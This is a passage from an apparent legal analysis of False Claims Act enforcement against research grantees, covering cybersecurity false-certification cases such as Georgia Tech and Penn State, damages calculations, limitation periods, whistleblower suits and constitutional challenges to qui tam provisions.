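Agencies have sometimes acted against grantees over undisclosed support before any settlement. Defino reports that NSF suspended 14 awards at one university during an investigation of its foreign funding, and four more at another institution. For a plaintiff, such suspensions are better evidence of materiality than a prosecutor's assurance that disclosure is important.

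### How defense contractors grade their own security

In October 2021, the Justice Department announced the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which uses the False Claims Act to enforce cybersecurity requirements. According to the department's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*, the initiative targets those who knowingly provide deficient security, misrepresent their security practices, or fail to monitor and report incidents. It covers grantees as well as contractors, but the most detailed rules apply to defense contracts.

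Those contracts often involve controlled unclassified information, government information that is sensitive but not secret, such as technical data with military uses. A contractor that handles it must follow Special Publication 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The contractor must also write a system security plan that describes its computer system and explains how it meets each requirement.

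The contractor then scores itself. It starts with 110 points and subtracts points for each missing safeguard, including five if it has no protection against malicious code. A contractor without a security plan can't calculate a score. Since December 2020, contractors have needed a score on file for each relevant system before they can win a contract. The Defense Department acknowledged when it adopted the rule that it can't inspect roughly 220,000 contractors every three years, so it relies mostly on these self-assessments. It has since finalized a program with stronger assessment requirements.

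A contractor with weak security could lawfully report its true score, even if it was below 110, as long as it had a plan and a date for fixing the gaps.

### Georgia Tech

The Astrolavos Lab at the Georgia Institute of Technology studies cybersecurity. In November 2021 Kyle Koza, a senior security engineer at the university, received a request to open the lab's servers to the internet. He noticed that they lacked the required software for detecting malware and intrusions. The lab's system administrator replied that the professor in charge wouldn't approve the software.

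Koza and his boss, Christopher Craig, filed a qui tam suit, *US ex rel Craig v. Georgia Tech Research Corp*, in July 2022. They alleged that the problem went well beyond one lab, and that the university's compliance staff were under heavy pressure to interpret the requirements so that whatever a lab already did would count as compliant (Craig and Koza 2022). For example, one requirement was to "terminate (automatically) user sessions", so that an abandoned computer would lock itself. The staff allegedly read the parentheses to mean that the automatic part was optional.

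The government took over part of the suit in February 2024. It was the first cybersecurity case the Justice Department had joined since launching the initiative, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Alleges Research Star Quarterbacks Pushed Back on Cybersecurity Compliance*. The Department of Justice's *United States’ Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024) focused on two contracts at the Astrolavos Lab. It alleged that the lab had no security plan until February 2020, more than three years after work began on the first contract, and that the plan then left out most of the lab's desktops and laptops. The lab ran without proper antivirus protection until December 2021. The professor had called the idea of installing it a "nonstarter" when a compliance employee suggested it in 2019.

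The most damaging evidence came from Rebecca Caravati, who managed the Georgia Tech Research Corporation, the nonprofit that signs the university's research contracts. She had trained colleagues on the False Claims Act, using slides about other universities that had paid large sums. In December 2021 she had accountants freeze billing on the first contract and warned in writing that further invoices could be considered false claims. The lab installed antivirus software within days. But in April 2022 the corporation billed the government for work done the previous July and August, before the software was installed, and it would be hard to argue that nobody recognized the risk in that invoice.

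The government also challenged the security score. In December 2020 Georgia Tech reported 98 out of 110 for its whole campus, which has hundreds of computer systems. Its compliance staff had written a model plan for a lab that used all of the university's standard solutions, and then scored the model. The Astrolavos Lab never received its own score. The compliance team's former head testified that the team had assessed a "fictitious" environment. Caravati had warned that the government would read the number as the university's overall score.

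Georgia Tech mainly argued that the security rules didn't apply because the lab did fundamental research, basic research that scientists are normally free to publish. There is little reason to make a lab guard results it is going to publish. The university also argued that the government had failed to adequately allege falsity, knowledge or materiality, according to Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025).

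On the government's account, this defense was weak for nearly all the work at issue. The first contract restricted publication from the start, and in 2019 the professor wrote that he couldn't share his slides with anyone outside the sponsoring agencies. The defense had some support in the second contract, which called only for fundamental research when the parties signed it in October 2022. But the lab asked for access to sensitive information, so a month later the parties added other tasks and the security clauses that went with them.

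On materiality, the government made a common-sense argument that it cared whether the lab was protected against cyberattacks because it had hired the lab to help stop them. The payment record is less helpful to the government. The Defense Department paid all 14 invoices on the second contract in full, including one submitted in April 2024, two months after the Justice Department had joined the case. The department's research agency did not demand that Georgia Tech fix the problems until August 2024, two weeks before the government filed its complaint. The officials who approved the invoices may not have known the details of the investigation, but a jury would have wanted to hear from them.

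The government and the Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled in September 2025, before the judge had ruled on whether the case could proceed. The corporation paid $875,000, half of it restitution, and Craig and Koza received $201,250, according to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. In the department's *Settlement Agreement*, the corporation "strictly denies" the allegations. The government never alleged that anyone had stolen data from the lab. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) called the amount surprisingly small, since the two contracts had brought in more than $30 million.

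### Penn State

Pennsylvania State University had settled a similar case for $1.25 million in October 2024. The whistleblower, Matthew Decker, a former chief information officer at the university's Applied Research Laboratory, received $250,000. The case covered 15 contracts or subcontracts involving the Defense Department or NASA between 2018 and 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*.

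Penn State's scores, unlike Georgia Tech's, showed that some safeguards were missing. The government alleged that the university misrepresented the dates by which it would add them and then didn't carry out its plans. It also alleged that Penn State used an outside cloud service that didn't meet the Defense Department's security requirements. The claim about the dates would have been harder to prove than the one about Georgia Tech's score, because a target date is only a promise. Years of inaction would be some evidence that the university never meant to keep it, though an overworked security office might also fail to act for years.

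Both universities were contractors, while Stanford, Maryland, Delaware and the Cleveland Clinic held or had applied for grants. The False Claims Act applies the same way to false claims under contracts and grants. But the security clauses at Georgia Tech came from the Defense Department's contracting rules, so a plaintiff suing a grantee would first have to find a comparable requirement in the grant's terms. Jenny told Congress that such requirements are common when a grant involves sensitive government data or personal health information.

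### Why the violations were provable and the payments small

These cases depended on facts that could be checked, not on the quality of the research. An investigator can compare a list of foreign contracts with a grant application and see that Huawei is missing. The Astrolavos Lab's first security plan is dated February 2020, which shows that the lab worked without one for three years. A score of 98 is false if the system it describes doesn't exist. An agency could ask for equally concrete statements about computing time, such as the names of everyone who used it.

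It was harder to prove that a university knew its certifications were false. Corcoran said that at Stanford the relevant information was scattered among offices, and the office that submitted proposals couldn't easily check it. This suggests bad management as much as deceit. Craig and Koza could show much more because they had worked inside Georgia Tech and had the emails.

Even so, the payments were small. Over five years the Justice Department settled 15 cyber fraud matters for more than $73.5 million, and a whistleblower settled another for $9 million, according to Jenny's June 2026 statement. Only two of these cases involved universities or other research institutions, and they brought in just over $2 million. She didn't name them, but Penn State and Georgia Tech together paid $2.125 million. Most of the money is recent. Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Cyber Fraud Push Yields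 Wave of Settlements* counted at least seven settlements in 2025, worth about $51 million.

The sums are probably small mainly because the government received the research it paid for, which makes its loss hard to measure. Georgia Tech's restitution was about 2 percent of the roughly $19.5 million in invoices that the government called false. Early settlement also lowers the amount. It lets the government avoid a ruling that its security rules don't cover university research, and it saves the university legal fees that can exceed the settlement.

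### Objections at the June 2026 hearing

A House Science subcommittee held a hearing on grant fraud and the False Claims Act on June 24, 2026, and members of both parties were dissatisfied. Zhang reports in *House Science Republicans Examine Grant Fraud* (2026) that Mike Haridopolos, a Florida Republican, wanted tougher consequences for institutions that commit research fraud, because Duke and others still receive large amounts of federal money. Jenny rejected his suggestion that the payments were a "slap on the wrist", citing their size and the bad publicity. She is right about Duke's settlement, but Georgia Tech's research corporation settled for about 0.2 percent of the more than $423 million in government contracts it entered into in 2022 alone.

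Jenny also said that none of the money recovered in fiscal year 2025 came from failures to disclose foreign funding. Jennifer Springmann, an investigator for NSF's inspector general, reported 15 False Claims Act settlements over ten years, worth nearly $9 million in total. She complained that public universities sometimes claim immunity from these suits as arms of their states.

Democrats called the hearing a pretext for cutting research budgets and objected to the use of the Act against diversity programs. Republicans pointed out that the government has no single system for disclosing foreign ties, so agencies don't share what they learn. Universities could fairly make a related complaint, since a professor with grants from three agencies may have to satisfy three sets of rules. Zhenan Bao, a chemical engineer at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that she follows the rules as best she can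 but worries about what would happen if she missed something. She might have to go through a long investigation before anyone accepted that the omission was honest.

The subcommittee's chairman, Rich McCormick, praised the cybersecurity cases because most of them involved misrepresentation rather than an actual breach. In the opening statement published by House Science Committee Republicans, he called this "the system working as intended", since the government had caught the false certification before it led to a national security incident. That description is too generous in Georgia Tech's case, because the Astrolavos Lab handled sensitive defense information without antivirus protection for at least two and a half years, and Georgia Tech's own staff got the software installed before anyone sued. McCormick was more convincing when he said that enforcement after the fact is no substitute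 for prevention, since a settlement in 2025 would not have recovered any data copied from the lab in 2020.

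## What does a violator owe if the government got the research?

When a grantee does the promised research but breaks a rule, a court has to decide how much the government lost. The False Claims Act triples that loss, so the decision can change what the grantee owes by millions of dollars, but the Act doesn't explain how to calculate the loss. Courts usually subtract the value of what the government received from what it paid. But in several grant cases, they have treated all the money as lost, even when the grantee did useful work with it.

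### Subtracting what the government received

Judge Tatel (2010), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, explained the usual method of calculating damages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired the company (SAIC) to advise it on standards for recycling contaminated materials from nuclear sites. SAIC certified that it had no conflicts of interest. But it was also working for companies on a project that recycled such materials, and one of its vice presidents sat on the board of a recyclers' trade association.

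A jury found that SAIC had knowingly made 60 false claims and 17 false statements. The trial judge had told the jurors to ignore the value of SAIC's work, so they set damages at the full $1,973,839.61 the commission had paid on those claims. Trebling and $577,500 in penalties brought the total to about $6.5 million. The same jurors awarded the government $78 on a separate breach of contract claim, for which the judge had asked them to value the tainted work.

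The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial on the fraud claims, partly because the trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees innocently knew to find that the company had a guilty state of mind. The court also rejected the instruction on damages. If the work has a market price, the loss is the difference between its value as promised and its value as delivered. If it has no market price, as with SAIC's advice, the jury should subtract the value of the work from the payments. The government can recover the full amount it paid only by proving that the work was worthless. It could argue that advice from a biased adviser is unusable, and SAIC could answer that the commission kept using its reports after discovering the conflicts.

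### When the whole grant is the loss

Lithium Power Technologies, a small battery company, won four research grants from the Air Force and a missile defense office under a program for small businesses. In its proposals it described facilities that were still under construction and claimed a cooperative arrangement with the University of Houston. In fact, it could only use the university's laboratories for a fee, as any member of the public could. The company then made batteries that both agencies found satisfactory.

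Judge Stewart (2009), in *United States ex rel. Longhi v. Lithium Power Technologies Inc*, acknowledged the irony but upheld damages for the full $1,657,455 in grants, trebled to $4,972,365. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that the military had paid to help deserving small businesses develop products they could sell, not to buy batteries, and that it lost the chance to give the money to a deserving business because of the company's lies.

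The Second Circuit applied the same approach to a university in *Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012). In 1997, Cornell's medical college and Wilfred van Gorp, a psychiatry professor there, applied for an NIH grant to train researchers in the neuropsychology of HIV and AIDS. They wrote that most of the trainees' clinical work would be with people who had HIV. Daniel Feldman, a trainee who left the program early, sued in 2003. According to his evidence, only three of the trainees' 165 clinical cases involved patients with HIV, several core courses did not meet regularly, and the committee that was supposed to evaluate the trainees never did. Another trainee had worked mainly on epilepsy and aging. Yet Cornell and van Gorp had kept telling NIH that the program had not materially changed.

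The jury rejected Feldman's claims about the original application and the first renewal, but found the defendants liable for the last three renewals. NIH had paid $285,238 under those renewals. The judge tripled that to $855,714, added $32,000 in penalties, and ordered the defendants to pay about $632,000 toward Feldman's legal fees and other costs. The total was more than five times the grant money at issue.

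Cornell argued that it should owe only the difference in value between the training it had promised and the training it gave. The Second Circuit disagreed because, although the trainees may have benefited, NIH had received nothing tangible and had lost the chance to fund a program that did what it wanted. The court also upheld the exclusion of evidence that NIH had responded to Feldman's complaints only by asking Cornell to investigate itself. Since *Escobar*, a court would probably be more willing to admit that evidence.

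These decisions conflict less than they seem to. Tatel cited *Longhi* as an example of a program that benefits others, where the government can easily show that it received nothing of value itself. But almost every research grant could fit that description. Cornell objected that the public ultimately benefits from all grants and contracts, so damages shouldn't depend on how directly the government benefits. It relied on *United States v. Hibbs*, a 1977 case in which the government had insured mortgages because of false certificates about the houses' condition. After the buyers defaulted, the Third Circuit awarded only the difference between the houses' value as described and their real value, not the whole debt.

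The Second Circuit answered that the government had received less of what it bargained for in cases like *Hibbs*, but something different in kind from Cornell. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't help the government much when a grantee does the promised research and breaks a rule along the way. If our university studies the right disease on an unencrypted server, NIH has received most of what it wanted. The government would have a better argument for recovering the whole grant if it could show that the agency would have refused to fund the work. In *Longhi*, the evaluator of the Air Force proposals said he would have rejected them if he had known about the company's earlier grants. But an agency that learned about an unencrypted server might have told the university to encrypt it.

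### A $2 million grant

Suppose our university receives $2 million over three years, draws the money in 12 quarterly requests, and knowingly makes a false certification with each one. Phillips & Cohen's *False Claims Act Penalties Annual Increase for Inflation* gives the current penalty as $14,308 to $28,619 per violation. The government normally raises the range every year, but it canceled the 2026 increase because a shutdown had prevented it from producing the necessary price data (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

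| What the government proves | Loss | Loss times three | Total with penalties on 12 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would have paid nothing, and received nothing it had bargained for | $2,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $6,171,696 to $6,343,428 |
| The research was worth $1.5 million | $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,671,696 to $1,843,428 |
| The certifications were false, but it can't prove a loss | $0 | $0 | $171,696 to $343,428 |

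The middle row assumes that the court subtracts the value of the research before trebling, as Tatel's formula implies. In a footnote, Stewart rejected that approach and said courts must treble first. Under his rule, our university would owe $6 million minus $1.5 million, or $4.5 million before penalties. The footnote made no difference to Lithium Power, since the court had found no tangible benefit to subtract. Subtracting first fits the Act better, because the Act trebles the government's damages rather than its payments.

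The last row shows that a university can owe money even if its violation cost the government nothing. The amount then depends on the number of claims. If the court counts only the grant application, our university owes at most $28,619. If it drew the money monthly and the court counts all 36 requests, it owes between $515,088 and $1,030,284. With 156 weekly requests, even the minimum would be $2,232,048, which is more than the grant. This is a little perverse, because a university that requests only what it currently needs, as NSF requires, will make more requests and so could owe more.

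Courts don't always impose a separate penalty for each payment request. Lithium Power submitted more than fifty invoices, but the trial court imposed four penalties, one for each contract, according to Washington Technology's *Court ruling puts ethics on the front burner* (2008). In *United States v. Karron* (2012), the Second Circuit upheld $4,036,500 in treble damages over a research grant, with a single penalty of $5,500. SAIC's penalties, by contrast, came to $7,500 for each of its 77 false claims and statements.

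Penalties can still be a large part of a judgment. Gibson Dunn reports that in March 2026, a court ordered a salesman in a health care kickback case to pay about $14.7 million in penalties on top of $16.3 million in trebled damages. Westchester County submitted roughly 1,800 payment vouchers, which would bring almost $26 million in penalties at today's minimum. If the government proved no loss, a grantee could argue that penalties that large violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. SAIC made that argument, but the D.C. Circuit didn't need to decide it.

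### Why settlements are usually smaller

The Justice Department accepts that the government's losses can be uncertain when a grantee delivers the research. In her June 2026 statement to Congress, Jenny said there "may be questions about the measure of the government's damages" in such cases, particularly over disclosure rules. She added that the government can suffer harm even if nobody can quantify it precisely.

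Jenny had been firmer at a conference in February, where she said that even damages that are hard to quantify can be quantified (Robinson, McCall and Maddoux, *What We Know About DOJ's New FCA Enforcement Priorities*, 2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Deputy Assistant Attorney General Addresses FCA Enforcement Priorities* (2026) likewise reports that the department isn't persuaded by complaints that damages are hard to measure. But Mintz's *Top 10 Takeaways on FCA Enforcement* (2026) notes that the department may decline to take over a case because taxpayers or agencies weren't harmed. A university's lawyers would therefore do better to argue that the agency lost nothing than that its loss can't be calculated.

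This uncertainty gives both sides a reason to settle. Our university might owe more than $6 million or less than $200,000, depending largely on how the court measures the loss. Even if the government wins a ruling on damages, it may not collect them. Cote had decided that Westchester's damages would be the full amount of its grants, or more than $150 million after trebling. But the government had not yet proved that the county acted knowingly, and it settled the fraud allegations for $30 million.

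The Justice Department also usually leaves penalties out of settlements to encourage defendants to cooperate. Gibson Dunn describes the IBM settlement, which included penalties, as a departure from longstanding policy. Jenny has said the department expects to seek penalties in other settlements over diversity programs.

Grantees can further reduce what they owe by reporting themselves. Under the Act, a court may award double instead of triple damages if the violator discloses everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any enforcement action begins and without knowing of an investigation. Few grantees will meet all those conditions, since an internal inquiry can easily take more than a month. The department can be more flexible in settlements, giving credit for voluntary disclosure, help with the investigation and fixing the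 problem, although its policy is to recover at least its full losses and certain costs. One home health company that paid $34 million in January 2026 earned credit for reporting itself and dismissing those responsible, among other things.

Research settlements can fall well below triple damages. Stanford, Dana-Farber, the Cleveland Clinic and Georgia Tech's research corporation each paid about one and a half to two times the restitution figure. If the government valued its loss at the full $2 million, our university might settle for $3 million or $4 million. It could pay far less if it persuaded the department that most of the research was sound.

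The department may accept less from a defendant whose financial records show that it can't pay the full amount, or let it pay in installments. It can also require further payments if the defendant later does well. In May 2026, a medical scanning company agreed to pay $8.3 million plus further amounts tied to its future revenue. A university with a large endowment will rarely qualify for a reduction on this ground, but a small company that has spent its grant and has little to sell might. Trebling the damages against such a company may greatly increase the judgment without adding much to what the government collects.

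### How long a plaintiff has to sue

Under section 3731 of the Act, a plaintiff must sue within six years of the violation or within three years after the responsible federal official learned, or should have learned, the important facts, whichever is later. A plaintiff cannot sue more than ten years after the violation.

Courts used to disagree about whether a relator could use the longer period if the government stayed out of the case. In *Cochise Consultancy v. United States ex rel. Hunt* (2019), the Supreme Court unanimously held that relators can. Billy Joe Hunt alleged that two defense contractors had defrauded the government over security work in Iraq until early 2007. He told federal agents in November 2010 and sued just under three years later, in November 2013. By then, more than six years had passed since the alleged fraud. The contractors argued that the three years should run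 from when Hunt himself knew of the fraud, which would have made his suit too late. The Court rejected that argument because a private relator is not an official of the United States.

The Court did not decide which official's knowledge counts. The government had argued that the official is the Attorney General or someone acting for the Attorney General. If that is right, a program officer at NSF could know about a violation for years without starting the three-year limitations period.

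Suppose our university applied for its grant in March 2019 and drew the money between January 2020 and December 2022, and the government had no reason to suspect a lie until a relator reported it in June 2027. If she sued that December, the six-year rule would cover only the last year of payments, while the longer period would cover the application and every payment. If she waited until late 2029, the ten-year limit would bar her claim over the application, but she could still sue over all the payments.

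Her filing would also protect the government. If the Justice Department later took over the suit, the law would treat its complaint over the same conduct as filed on the day she filed. According to Mintz, the department doesn't consider old conduct a reason to drop a case, but Robinson and colleagues report that it will consider arguments that time has made the case hard to prove.

Delay can also hurt a grantee. NSF lets a university discard its financial records three years after the award ends, which may be long before a relator sues. The plaintiff would still have to prove the case, but the university might have thrown away emails showing that it believed its certifications were true. A careful grantee would keep the evidence behind each certification for at least ten years.

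## Who can sue, and who can be sued?

Somebody our university has never heard of may sue it, perhaps years after its grant has ended. Relators don't have to show that the fraud harmed them or that they worked for the defendant. A competitor sued over the highway guardrails, a housing nonprofit sued Westchester County, and a biologist in Wales sued Dana-Farber. But the Justice Department can take over a relator's case or end it, and relators can't sue some kinds of grantees.

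### From a sealed complaint to a share of the money

Suppose a data manager at our university knows that the university never encrypted its patient data, and she has kept the emails that prove it. She needs a lawyer, because relators may not represent themselves. The lawyer files her complaint in federal court under seal, so that neither the public nor the university can see it, and sends the Justice Department a copy with her evidence. As the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) explained in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources*, the department then has 60 days to decide whether to intervene, but courts often extend the deadline. In the Georgia Tech case, the department took about 19 months.

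In May 2026 the Justice Department promised to review some new suits within 60 days if it can, and within 120 at most. As written, the promise covers only suits over benefits programs that states run with federal money, so a relator suing over a research grant may still wait a long time.

While the data manager's suit is pending, no other private person can bring one based on the same facts. A colleague who files a week later will probably get nothing, and because her suit is under seal, he may not know that she filed first.

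If the department intervenes, it runs the case. The data manager remains a party, but the department can settle over her objection if the judge finds the terms fair and reasonable. If the department declines to intervene, she can pursue the case herself, and it can join later if it shows good cause.

Between January 2009 and June 2020, the Justice Department intervened in about a quarter of whistleblower cases, and roughly 90 percent of those ended in a settlement, according to Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority*. Only about 10 percent of the cases it declined settled. The gap overstates how much the department's help matters, because the department presumably joins the stronger cases. The department can also misjudge a case, as it did when it declined to join the suit against Duke, which settled for $112.5 million.

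A successful relator usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the department intervened and 25 to 30 percent if it didn't, plus reasonable legal fees and costs. If our university settled for $3 million, the data manager would get $450,000 to $750,000 with intervention, or $750,000 to $900,000 without it. A court can limit her to 10 percent or less if her case rested mainly on information from public hearings, government reports or the news media.

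### When the government ends the case

Jesse Polansky, a doctor, sued Executive Health Resources in 2012 for allegedly helping hospitals charge Medicare inpatient rates for outpatient care. The Justice Department declined to intervene, and the case spent years in discovery, the stage at which each side collects evidence. The company also demanded documents and testimony from the government. By 2019 the department had decided that the suit wasn't worth the burden, and it asked the court to dismiss the case over Polansky's objection.

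The Supreme Court ruled for the department, holding that the government can seek to dismiss a relator's suit as long as it has intervened at some point, even if it declined at the start. The relator must receive notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and the judge may consider how much the relator has invested in the case. But the judge should grant the government's request in all but the most exceptional cases.

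In a recent example from clinical research, Brook Jackson alleged that Pfizer had given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fabricated or manipulated data, and that the agency would not have authorized Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine if it had known. Jackson had worked for Ventavia, a company that ran three of the vaccine's test sites. The Justice Department declined to take over her case and later intervened to dismiss it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden several agencies with discovery. On November 13, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*

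The reference to policy is a little worrying in a case about research, because officials who have publicly supported a project may not want a court to examine it. After *Polansky*, even a relator with good evidence has little chance of continuing her suit if the government wants it dismissed. The dismissal left the government free to bring Jackson's claims itself, but it has shown no interest in doing so.

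### Suing with public information

Jenny told Congress that most relators used to be insiders who had seen the fraud themselves. But more than 45 percent of the suits since fiscal year 2024 came from data miners, people and firms that search public government data for signs of fraud, according to Justice Department figures that Gibson Dunn cites. Relators are also filing more suits, with about 980 in fiscal year 2024, nearly 1,300 in 2025, and more than 780 in the first half of 2026.

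Under the Act's public-disclosure bar, a court must normally dismiss a relator's suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, in certain federal hearings, or in a federal report, audit or investigation. There is an exception for an "original source", which broadly means someone who told the government before the information became public, or who can add something important from independent knowledge and gives it to the government before suing. Our data manager could probably sue even after a newspaper had reported the missing encryption, because her emails would show who knew about it.

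The public disclosure bar puts data miners in a weaker position because they rely on public information. But the government can lift the bar by opposing dismissal, and the bar doesn't stop it from pursuing the case itself. Gibson Dunn points out that this gives data miners an especially strong reason to persuade the Justice Department to intervene. In April 2026 the department began inviting them to explain their methods to its fraud lawyers, and it said it would give priority to those who investigate carefully before filing. Outside investors increasingly fund these suits, which may encourage more of them.

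Data mining probably works less well on grants than on medical bills, because the false statement is usually in an application or a payment request, and agencies don't routinely publish those. A professor's paper may list a Chinese foundation as a funder, but an outsider can't see whether the university told NIH about the money. The outsider could request the application under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that an agency's written response to such a request counts as a report under the public-disclosure bar. A suit based on that response could therefore be dismissed.

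The bar is less of a problem for outsiders who find duplicated images in published papers. The Act's list of public sources doesn't mention scientific journals, although a court might treat them as news media.

### Protection from retaliation

Unlike a data miner, an insider risks her job. Section 3730(h) of the Act forbids employers to fire, demote or harass employees, contractors or agents for trying to stop false claims. If our data manager were fired for this, she could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay, interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees.

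A university employee who sues for retaliation would have to show that she did something the Act protects, that the university knew about it, and that it punished her for it. Jackson's retaliation claim against Ventavia failed on the first two requirements. She had repeatedly told her supervisors that the vaccine trial was breaking its own rules, and recommended that they pause enrollment. Ventavia fired her on the day she contacted the FDA, about two weeks after she started work. The district court ruled that she hadn't adequately alleged any protected activity or that Ventavia knew of it, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed.

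An employee who complains that a study is badly run may have no protection under the Act, even if she is right. She is safer if she writes to her manager that the institution is making false statements to the government to get money.

Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code gives broader protection to employees of grantees, and also covers employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and subgrantees. An employee needs a reasonable belief that she has evidence of gross mismanagement of the grant, gross waste of federal money, an abuse of authority, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a violation of a law or regulation related to the grant. The law protects her if she reports this to, among others, an inspector general, a member of Congress, the agency staff who oversee the grant, or a manager whose job includes dealing with misconduct. She doesn't need to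 suspect a false claim, so section 4712 fits a laboratory worker who says that a study endangers its volunteers much better than section 3730(h) does.

A whistleblower can't go straight to court under section 4712. She must first complain to the agency's inspector general, and can sue only if the agency denies her relief or misses the deadline to decide, which is generally 210 days. Section 4712 also doesn't double her lost pay.

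### Do these suits deter fraud?

A whistleblower suit recovers money from one defendant, but it may save the government much more by deterring others from fraud. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) estimated this deterrent effect for Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and disabled people. The study examined four sets of successful suits, involving hundreds of defendants in total. For each set, it measured Medicare's spending on the kind of treatment that the relators had called fraudulent, including spending at providers nobody had sued.

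Leder-Luis had to estimate how much Medicare would have spent without the suits. He used a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other treatments whose spending had followed a similar path before the suits began. Spending on an abused treatment can grow unusually and may have no good match in the same years, so the study also used treatments that had grown similarly at other times and shifted their dates to line up.

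The suits settled for a total of $1.9 billion. Over the five years after relators filed them, Medicare spent an estimated $18.9 billion less on the suspect treatments than it otherwise would have, net of increased spending on substitutes. The savings averaged 6.8 times the settlement, but the ratio varied widely among the four sets of suits. In 2018, federal agencies spent less than $108.5 million on all whistleblower cases and recovered $2.1 billion from them. A check on one spinal procedure found no evidence that enforcement had harmed patients.

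These numbers come from some of the largest successful cases, and an average suit probably deters much less. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any effect on types of fraud that the relators hadn't identified. Leder-Luis also didn't compare the current system with one without whistleblower suits, in which the government might have brought some of the same cases itself.

Two other studies also suggest that antifraud laws deter misconduct. *Deterrence Effects of Antifraud and Abuse Enforcement in Health Care* (Howard and McCarthy, 2021) examined a Justice Department investigation of hospitals that allegedly billed Medicare for unnecessary heart defibrillators. Using Florida records, it estimated that the investigation reduced unnecessary implants by 22 percent. It put the national savings over ten years at $2.7 billion, nearly ten times what the hospitals paid in settlements. Outside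 Medicare, Berger and Lee found that the probability of fraud fell by 11.5 percent after companies became exposed to general state false claims acts. The effect was larger where whistleblowers could earn more.

None of these studies covered research grants, and suits over grants probably don't produce the savings seen in Medicare. Many hospitals bill Medicare for the same procedures, so one suit can warn all of them, and economists can see their response in the bills. Grants are much more varied. An agency such as NIH also has a research budget that it normally spends in full. If a university doesn't submit a dishonest application, NIH will fund somebody else's, and taxpayers will save nothing. Taxpayers still benefit if the money goes to a more honest scientist, but that benefit won't appear in spending data.

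The incentive to comply is also weaker in research. A hospital that overbills keeps the money until somebody sues, whereas a scientist who fakes an image may build a career on it while the university usually pays the settlement. The threat of a suit will therefore deter the scientist mainly if it makes the university check its researchers' work. Training on other universities' settlements did not get Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab to install antivirus software.

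Relators may not sue over small grants. In Leder-Luis's model, a relator and her lawyer sue when their expected reward exceeds their costs. If a case has an even chance of a $500,000 settlement and the relator would receive 20 percent of it, her expected reward is $50,000. A lawyer could easily spend more than that on the case. The suit might still be worthwhile for the public if it made fifty other universities more careful, but the relator's reward doesn't include that benefit.

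### Can the Constitution's critics stop private suits?

Some judges doubt that Article II of the Constitution allows Congress to let private people sue for the government. Article II gives executive power to the President, who must take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and sets rules for appointing federal officers. In 2024 Judge Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, issued what the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the first ruling to strike down the qui tam provisions, which authorize these private suits. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had accused her employer and related companies of using false diagnosis codes to inflate their Medicare payments. Mizelle dismissed the suit, ruling that Zafirov was acting as an officer of the United States without a proper appointment.

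The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling on September 1, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*. To be an officer, a person must both exercise significant government authority and hold a continuing position. The judges decided only that relators don't hold a continuing position. A relator's role ends with her case, she receives at most one payment, and nobody can replace her if she gives up. The judges compared her to a surgeon whom the government paid for each pension applicant he examined. The Supreme Court decided in 1879 that the surgeon was not an officer.

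The judges ruled on that narrow ground without deciding whether relators exercise significant authority. They sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether relators use power that belongs to the President alone, and whether the President has too little control over them. Minsky (2026) reports in *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling* that on November 12 the Eleventh Circuit also sent back a case about alleged fraud in a program for disadvantaged small businesses.

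The government can answer the argument about control by pointing to *Polansky*, since it can end nearly any suit it dislikes. It can also rely on the history that Justice Scalia recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). Qui tam suits seem to have begun in England around the end of the 13th century, and the first US Congress passed many laws that rewarded informers. The Court relied partly on this history to hold that relators have standing, meaning that a federal court can hear their claims, but it expressly declined to decide the Article II question.

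According to Mintz's *Qui Tam Quandaries*, the government has narrowed its defense of qui tam suits and now relies heavily on their history. It has even acknowledged that the suits would raise "substantial questions" if they were new. This defense is lukewarm, but it may be enough, because the challengers have to explain why a Congress that included several framers of the Constitution passed so many similar laws if the Constitution forbade them.

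The challenge with the most money at stake is in the Third Circuit, where Janssen is appealing a $1.64 billion award. Crowell's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* describes it as the largest judgment ever in a case the government declined to join. At the hearing in March 2026, Judge Chung questioned why the challengers were attacking the whole law and not just its use in cases like this one, according to Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate*. A ruling limited to declined cases would still matter a great deal to grantees, because it could have stopped the suit against Duke. But the court has sent the case to mediation and may never rule if the parties settle.

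A Texas medical practice that lost a trial over its Medicare bills is making similar arguments in the Fifth Circuit. The full court upheld qui tam suits in 2001, but two of its judges have recently expressed doubts about that decision, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit refused in January to revisit its own precedent.

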